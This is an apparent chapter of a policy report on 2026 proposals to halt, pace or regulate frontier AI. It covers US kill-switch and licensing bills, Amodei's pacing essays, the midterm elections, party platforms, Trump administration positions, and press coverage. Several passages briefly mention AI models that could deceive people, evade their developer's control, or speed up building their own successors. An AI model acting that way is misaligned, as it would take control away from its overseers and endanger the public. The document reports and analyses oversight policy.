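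Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It also covers emergency powers. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

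On a broad reading, that trigger is looser than the FRONTIER Act's, because a model might be able to cause catastrophic harm without any sign that it is about to do so. Officials could say this of several leading models at once. The sponsors do not seem to intend a general halt. Moran has since argued, in an op-ed for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that Republicans should offer voters safeguards that still let America move fast.

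### More Republicans, but fewer for the stronger powers

Neither of Bernie Sanders's proposed halts, the data center moratorium and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has a Republican sponsor. Three of the five texts below have at least one.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Strongest power | Trigger | Acceptance scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Suspend a model's development, release or internal use | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 4 |
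| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | One Republican, one Democrat | Order a slowdown or shutdown | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | 4 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan, a Democrat | Block a model | Danger | 3 at most |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Schiff, a Democrat | Refuse approval | Any planned release of an advanced model | 3 |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | One Republican, two Democrats | Limit the growth of capabilities | A decision by CAISI | 2 |

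The SAFE AI Act already has the support from both parties that stage 4 requires, and it scores low only because nobody has introduced it. The July bills reached stage 4 on the day their sponsors introduced them, so reaching that stage is weak evidence that the House would pass them.

Republican support was widest for the July FRONTIER Act, which would have limited state laws and reserved its strongest power for emergencies. Ripon Advance, a news service that follows centrist Republicans, stressed in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules. But not all Republicans want to override the states. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy praises the SAFE AI Act for letting Utah set its own safeguards.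 The December texts are also only days old and could still attract more sponsors.

The bills already introduced will expire in early January, as Sanders's will, so the December texts are starting points for negotiation in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers but not the White House. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a bill without the support of many Republicans would need the president's consent. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate on AI safety.

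### What Amodei accepts and what he refuses

In November 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Sanders's office had already quoted similar promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei's promise includes no test and no outside judge, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would stop in any particular situation.

During 2026, Amodei moved from asking for tests to asking for a slowdown. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The accompanying proposals included mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for tools.

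By September, Amodei was asking for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident suggested that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do enormous damage. The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

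Amodei wrote in the same essay that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are far more useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about technical research, but the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant to give time to build institutions. Bullock argues that the government cannot build the expertise to regulate AI in days or even months, which suggests that a few years' head start would have helped.

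In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The draft would have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft set out proposals the company had been making since June.

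Amodei's next essay asked for more than the draft had offered. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
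- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, officials could stop a company from training a model, which would be a halt for that company. Yet the same essay says that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. Amodei apparently accepts officials stopping a particular project for a stated reason, but not stopping the whole field as a precaution.

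Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and safe development is possible. The first reason also counts against slowing down, since rivals would gain ground in either case. He proposes combining domestic limits with tighter controls on chips, remote computing and the theft of model weights, so that the United States can slow down and stay ahead. On this view, how long it can slow down depends on the size of its lead. Someone who thought the lead was large, or that China would agree to stop too, could accept all of this and still support a pause.

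Which obstacles make a halt "infeasible" also depends on who is speaking. Campaigners can fairly count Amodei's opposition as an obstacle. By Lawford-Smith's test, Amodei can cite China and rival companies, but not Anthropic's own reluctance.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. If a company finished a new frontier model every four months, a two-week wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12% at most, and other research could continue meanwhile. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This delay is about a third as long as the six-month pause the 2023 letter requested, and it applies to only one model at one company. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

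Other company leaders have so far committed to less. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. In early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Praising an essay commits a company to very little. It would mean much more if Altman's or Musk's company endorsed the SAFE AI Act, whose growth limits would bind it by law.

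### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

Some critics think pacing is too weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to assume careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this and calls Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, companies that move more slowly will reach the same danger a little later. But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should let states go further and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits.

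Supporters of a ban reacted similarly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought Amodei's proposals would still allow dangerous progress. Greg Casar, the House sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, said, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei's second principle would also let officials block such a system, but only after someone had proposed to build it and an agency had judged the risk unacceptable.

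Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but objects to his interests. He notes that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and evaluators on ordinary salaries would eventually apply to work there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed.

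A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position, so Anthropic does have a motive to want one. But the 14-day wait and the delayed training run are evidence of more than self-interest, since they burden only Anthropic. Karpf's other charge, that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, is weaker. The September essay already asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and the November one says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, which addresses the question of who employs them but might widen the pay gap.

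Conservatives have been unenthusiastic for other reasons. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei was asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. The magazine described the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". Even Obernolte, who sponsored a power to suspend models, said that regulation must not undermine American innovation. Republicans who think this way might accept an emergency power that officials rarely use, but would find a permanent limit on growth much harder to support.

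### A step toward a halt, or a replacement for one

Conditional limits could make a halt easier to reach. Bullock argues for federal legislation on the grounds that serious intervention may become necessary within a few years, and that the government needs staff and legal powers before then. Even a badly run regulator would leave a legal framework that a later administration could use. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment, and a halt would need the same verification. A working kill switch would also help enforce a halt. If Congress voted for one, inspectors who already knew the companies could oversee it.

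Conditional limits could also replace a halt. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban, and a politician who had voted for the SAFE AI Act could tell them the problem was being addressed. If Congress created a regulator first, it would remove much of the argument for the temporary pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, though not for the permanent ban on superintelligence.

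The strength of the limits affects which of these happens. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's October draft could prevent stronger regulation and arguably make it even harder to stop a dangerous release. A weak law can use up the political attention that a stronger one would need. It can also bar officials from using other powers, as the July FRONTIER Act would have done.

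The proposals have become stronger so far. The June draft had no clear way to make a company act on an audit, the July bill would allow a model to be suspended, and the December draft would allow limits on the growth of capabilities. Company proposals seem to have helped. In September, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" and wanted to make them mandatory (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). But Congress has passed none of these texts. In Britain, by contrast, the government responded to Alex Sobel's bill by looking at narrower measures.

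Better evidence would come from what people do after a conditional limit becomes law. If the limit is a step toward a halt, some of its sponsors should go on to support one, and the regulator should be able to tighten the limit without a new vote. If it is a replacement for a halt, legislators and companies will cite the new rules as a reason to oppose anything stronger, and support for a ban should fall when pollsters repeat the same question. The next serious incident would be a harder test, because officials with the power to stop models would have to decide whether to use it, and companies that had accepted that power in principle would have to decide whether to fight it in court.

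## Party platforms, the 2026 elections and the positions of governments

No major national party in the United States or Britain appears to have adopted a halt to frontier AI, nor does any government whose agreement a worldwide halt would need. Data center moratoria have gone further. The Democratic Party of Texas put one in its platform in June 2026, and in November voters in dozens of American towns and counties approved limits on data centers.

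### Why a platform counts for more than a bill

A bill commits only its sponsors, so Sanders and Casar could introduce a ban on superintelligence without asking any other Democrat to agree. A candidate's pledge is a little stronger in that voters can punish a winner who breaks it, but it still covers only one vote.

Because a platform is a promise by the whole party, cautious members can support a policy in it without seeming radical, and campaigners can quote it to hesitant leaders. American platforms don't bind members of Congress, who often ignore them. British manifestos have more force because, by convention, the House of Lords does not vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise. A bill to halt frontier AI would therefore be easier to pass if the winning party had promised it in its manifesto.

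Government policy matters most because a government can make time for a bill in the legislature, direct agencies to enforce it and negotiate with other countries. But a president's remark to reporters is not yet policy, and it can change within a week. The position is much firmer once it is written into an order, a bill or an agreement.

### What the parties have put in writing

American parties write their national platforms every four years, so the current ones date from the summer of 2024. The Republican platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI and supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The Democratic platform supported Biden's approach of promoting AI while managing its risks. Neither platform proposed a halt, and both predate the superintelligence statement and the bills that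 followed it.

The closest thing Republicans have to a newer platform is a framework the White House proposed in 2026. It would override state AI laws and create no new regulators, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Sanders-Casar pause directly conflicts with the framework because the pause would last until a new federal department was running. Congress has not enacted the framework, and some Republicans have sponsored bills that go well beyond it.

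State parties have gone further. Texas Democrats added a data center moratorium to their platform at a convention in Corpus Christi (Koithan, 2026, *Texas Republicans and Democrats stake out divergent takes on data centers*). At the Texas Republican convention that month, a committee proposed giving local governments control over data centers. Rural delegates seemed to support this strongly, but it may conflict with the priorities of the Republican governor, Greg Abbott (Schneider, 2026, *Texas Republicans press for local control over spread of AI data centers*). Local control would allow a county to impose a moratorium but would not itself be one.

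When Texas Democrats adopted their moratorium, they had not won a statewide race since 1994, and a party that doesn't expect to govern risks little by making promises. In November, they won the governorship. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Democratic governors of Texas and Georgia to restrict construction further. The new Texas governor must now decide whether to act on the platform, but a statewide moratorium would still need the legislature's approval and is not likely to pass.

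National Democrats have no agreed position. In August, likely candidates for the party's 2028 presidential nomination avoided saying whether they supported Sanders's call for a pause (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*). A month later, possible candidates were hurrying to respond to public anxiety about AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Sanders still wasn't satisfied. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now".

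Data centers are an easier subject for these candidates, who can oppose building them without having a view on superintelligence. In October, Cohen's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (2026) argued that the issue could bring rural and urban, red and blue communities into a larger Democratic coalition. A Common Dreams op-ed the following week, *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), urged the whole party to adopt the policy before the midterms.

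Two weeks after the vote, a group of leading and newly elected House Democrats, though not the party as a whole, called for a national moratorium, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). This gives Sanders's data center bill more support than it had in March, but it does not amount to adoption by the party's leadership, which stage 5 of the acceptance scale requires.

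Progressives mostly favour moratoria and protections for workers, while business-friendly Democrats prefer milder versions, such as pacing AI instead of banning it. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe at least two other groups, one that wants to start with uncontroversial disclosure rules and another that wants outside audits and limits on chip exports. A party insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." A Democratic group has since begun work on an AI agenda for 2028 (ABC News, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026), so the next national platform could be quite different.

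### Parties in Britain, Germany and Canada

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework covering AI in every sector. Neither party proposed a pause or a ban. Labour's promise closely resembles the binding regulation that, according to Sobel, more than 125 British lawmakers support. A Labour MP can therefore join that campaign without going beyond the party's manifesto.

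According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), ControlAI, which runs the campaign, is also active in Germany and Canada. The governing parties in both countries have promised more AI. The 2025 coalition agreement between Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats proposed an AI computing centre with 100,000 specialised chips. Canada's Liberals campaigned that year on new AI infrastructure and a tax credit for smaller businesses that adopt AI. Both countries are trying to catch up with the United States and China. Their parties might find a ban on superintelligence easier to accept than a data centre moratorium, because neither country is close to building superintelligence but both want data centres.

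### How candidates used AI in the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had aired advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won South Carolina's Senate race, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

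The clearest results came from local ballot measures. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, almost half of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026). Merchant overstates the results by describing all 40 as votes to halt, suspend or ban construction. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, but the measure in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operational conditions on large data center companies that seek tax breaks.

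Measures like these usually reach the ballot where residents are already organising against a project, so the result of 40 out of 41 can't be generalised to all American towns. Still, such a lopsided result is stronger evidence than a poll, because voters were making binding decisions about their own towns and could have chosen the tax revenue instead. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned the morning after the votes that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the data center capacity planned in the United States.

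### What the campaign money bought

Most AI money in the midterms went through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One tracker that Gage uses counted $72.3 million, of which groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million and industry groups that want less spent $27.9 million. Some of the money behind the pro-regulation groups came from people in the AI industry. Another tracker put total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

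| Network | Who is behind it | What it wants | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law overriding the states | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier companies | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
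| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | The same | All six of its targets lost |

The biggest fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little on policy from his defeat. The race took about 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

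After that, the networks became cautious. As of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

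As Gage warns, the pro-regulation groups' successes are hard to separate from the Democratic wave. The combined "11 for 11" record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together counts the Republican senator Jon Husted twice, because both groups targeted him. They defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost in Los Angeles. The wave can't explain his defeat, but that is only one race.

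In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Across the races in the table, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than their AI donors did.

None of the four networks made a halt its main demand. Public First's largest known supporter is Anthropic, whose chief executive calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its donations to a nonprofit linked to the network could not be spent on elections. If these groups gain influence in Congress, they will probably use it to win audits and safety standards. Members of Congress who support a ban on superintelligence may have less to fear from Leading the Future than before the election, but they still have no comparable group to fund them.

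### Did AI decide the election?

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a major factor, or even a crucial one, in how they voted. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. But Hashim, who edits an AI policy newsletter and argues for strong AI laws, thought AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

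Hashim is probably right. A voter can call several issues a major factor, and the exit poll combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills. Democrats also won with very different candidates, from a religious moderate in Kansas to a progressive in Michigan. A general revolt against the president's party explains these wins more easily than AI does. Irwin and colleagues suggest that AI mattered indirectly, by adding to worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the rich.

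Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll from late September, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Another 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, a gap well within the margin of error, and 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, as Labow reported. Either party could gain by taking a clear position, but voters who trust neither may also doubt that either would enforce a halt against wealthy companies.

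Politicians often act on what they think an election meant, whether or not they are right. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Supporters of a moratorium can cite the same election for their own policy. Irwin and colleagues think Congress might now seriously consider bans on new data centers, and even on superintelligence.

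Congress could consider a halt and still be far from passing one. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Those counts also require every Democrat to vote for the bill, which is hard to imagine for a halt when the party can't agree on a plan.

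### The Trump administration

Trump's tone on AI changed several times in the fall of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he hosted President Xi Jinping, and the two governments agreed to talk about AI, but at the United Nations he also denounced a "globalist scheme" to control it.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that it has four layers of controls and audits, and that the signatories left open whether to turn them into law. Amodei said the accord encourages companies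 to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

Audits and controls affect how companies build AI, but they don't stop anyone from building it. The accord is "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face embarrassment, not a fine. Six large companies have already accepted its commitments, which may make it easier for Congress to pass a law requiring them. But a company can also cite the accord to tell legislators that it has already dealt with the problem.

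The accord's title uses "super intelligence" in an unusual way. The same day, Trump signed an order introducing the term across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The order makes it the government's preferred term for AI in general, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This could be awkward for campaigners, because a "ban on superintelligence" now sounds like a ban on all AI, including the chatbots voters use. Bills contain their own definitions, so the order wouldn't change what they prohibit, but most voters will never read those definitions.

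In October, Trump created an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

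Trump moved from dismissing the danger to accepting some light safeguards, but did not support a halt. Hashim thought the midterm defeat might persuade Trump to sign a strong AI law that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. The remarks of 19 November, two weeks after the election, are evidence against that. But Trump changed position often in three months and could do so again after a serious incident.

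### Britain and the European Union

The British government has rejected a ban on superintelligence, but it has raised AI's status within government. The prime minister who took office in the summer of 2026 appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed this was significant. She would consider the campaign a success if the government officially recognised superintelligent AI as a national and global security threat, set guardrails and invested seriously in Britain's own AI. The government could do all of that without endorsing a halt. The investment might make a halt harder, since Britain would then have more companies that a halt would hurt.

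The EU has chosen to regulate AI through its AI Act, which prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in that group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the same threshold, but it would require an American company that crossed it to stop, whereas the EU requires the company to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a dangerous model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, but this power applies to individual models and is not a moratorium. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's other rules, mainly to help European businesses.

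Europe could not stop frontier development by itself, because most of it takes place in the United States and China, but its cooperation would matter for enforcing an international halt. Chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the most advanced chips, so Europe could help restrict the supply to a country that broke the agreement.

### China and what the summits put in writing

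China's published policy combines rapid adoption of AI with international oversight. A government plan from August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. In July 2025, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, along with an action plan on governance that covers safety risks. None of these proposals would stop frontier development. China's leaders may be more worried in private than in public, but campaigners can't count private worry as a government position.

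The September summit produced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House recorded the channel in a fact sheet, which Amodei welcomed, but the fact sheet is one government's account of the meeting, not a treaty. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that within days Trump was again rejecting such calls. If the president opposes cooperation on safety, the purpose of the dialogue is unclear, though it may be to prevent an accident from becoming a military crisis.

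Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

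The omission matters because the two countries have put a similar promise in writing before. According to the White House's account of a November 2024 meeting, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A wider promise may be missing from the 2026 statements because officials had not settled what it covered, or because one side never agreed to it.

"Always under human control" could in principle support a ban on superintelligence, since campaigners argue that nobody could control it. But any company or government can say that its own AI is under control, and the phrase gives no way to check the claim. The dialogue may be more useful, because regular talks and an incident channel are a small start on the joint procedure that Lawford-Smith's test requires, though they do not yet limit anything.

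### Has any government endorsed a halt?

None of the governments that would have to agree to a halt to frontier AI has endorsed one. The three bills that would impose a halt are still at stage 3 of the acceptance scale, while a data center moratorium is at stage 5 in Texas because of the Democratic platform.

Unsurprisingly, no government has offered to stop alone, since it would give up an advantage and get nothing certain in return. A government would give up much less by promising to stop if its main rivals did the same under inspection. The US and Chinese governments have had two summits and a new dialogue in which to make that offer, but neither has made it publicly.

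## Press coverage and the AI incidents of 2026

In September 2026, news outlets covered bills to ban superintelligence much like other political disputes, reporting on their sponsors, opponents and arguments over detail. Three years earlier, prominent critics of the pause letter had mostly attacked its signatories' motives or understanding of the technology. The change in coverage had begun before the series of AI incidents in the summer of 2026, but the incidents helped bring it about.

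### Attention, framing and legitimacy

Press coverage can show how much journalists discuss a halt, how they frame it and whether they treat it as a legitimate option. More coverage doesn't always mean more legitimacy, since an idea can get a lot of coverage because people ridicule it. A frame is a report's account of what the problem is, who is responsible and what anyone should do about it. For example, one reporter could frame a data center moratorium as a story about electricity bills, while another could frame the same moratorium as a story about human extinction.

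The most useful tool for judging legitimacy comes from the communication scholar Daniel Hallin, who sorted political views into three spheres in *The Uncensored War* (1986), his study of American reporting on Vietnam. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume everyone agrees and see no need to quote an opponent. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes most elections and debates in Congress, they quote both sides and try to stay neutral. In the sphere of deviance, they ignore or mock views they consider unworthy of a hearing.

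Hallin's research is also a reason not to give the press too much credit. In the interview *The Media and War*, Hallin disputes the belief, held by many supporters of the Vietnam war, that television turned Americans against it. In Hallin's account, reporting became more critical largely because politicians had begun to disagree about the war. Respectful coverage of a halt may likewise follow from a senator proposing one.

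Heavy coverage can work against a halt. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) points out that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" is easily shortened to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Its example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest advocates of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

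### What the content analyses have measured

No published content analysis seems to cover the debate over a halt itself. The closest is by Anthis and colleagues, who identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main debates about the technology. However, they used software to find clusters of related words, not policy proposals, and the newspaper articles they analyzed end in June 2024.

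Studies of the coverage's tone have had mixed results. The European Commission's research service, JRC (2025), found that mainstream coverage of generative AI was mostly positive, with an emphasis on growth and innovation. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a huge increase in coverage after ChatGPT's release and a shift toward a cautious, "even alarmist" stance. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, also found a cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. These results are compatible, because the researchers studied different outlets and a newspaper can cover AI favourably in its business pages and negatively elsewhere. The finding about current effects matters most here, since superintelligence is a future technology.

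*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classified the harms reported in news articles. Among American articles that mentioned any harm, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms and 20% covered failures of AI safety. Right-leaning outlets tended to discuss safety in terms of extinction or loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems. The paper gives examples of this difference but does not count how often it occurs. Still, the difference suggests that an argument for a halt based on loss of control could appeal to conservative editors too.

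The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes the study that bears most directly on legitimacy, which found that three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study, said journalists should arguably have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance". Coverage that treats AI as inevitable implies that governments can manage it but can't stop it, which leaves a halt close to Hallin's sphere of deviance, the views journalists treat as outside legitimate debate.

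| Study | Corpus | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 English-language newspaper articles, 2018 to June 2024; 1.4 million Twitter posts; 57 interviews | Software grouped words by context, and researchers labelled the groups |
| Allaham and colleagues | 31,252 free online articles from six countries, January 2022 to October 2024 | An OpenAI model sorted harms into seven types, and researchers checked samples by hand |
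| University of Manchester | *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* and *Folha de S.Paulo*, June 2020 to September 2023 | Researchers looked for recurring ways of writing about AI |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three leading US dailies | Content analysis of frames and tone |

Existing coding schemes would also need a code for the policy an article proposes. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises a scheme with four narratives, including existential risk and acceleration. None of them is a policy, so an article warning of extinction would get the same code whether it proposed a ban or more safety research.

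### How to count coverage of a halt

A researcher could fill this gap by searching a news archive. The simplest method is to count the articles that contain a phrase, as Nerlich (2023) does in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*. On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched the Nexis database for "existential risk" together with AI and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. But such a count includes articles quoting people who reject the idea. Nerlich cites an article in which the astronomer Martin Rees says that AI "won't herald the death of humanity".

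A better count would have four steps:

1. Search month by month from January 2023 for articles in which a term for AI appears within a few words of "pause", "halt", "moratorium", "ban" or "prohibit".
2. Separate original stories from reprints. Reprints show how far a story spread, while original stories show how many newsrooms chose to cover it.
3. Have two people independently read a random sample from each month. They would record whether the article is about a halt, which kind, who speaks, whether a critic appears and whether the reporter treats the proposal as serious.
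4. Scale the sample up and divide by the number of all AI articles that month.

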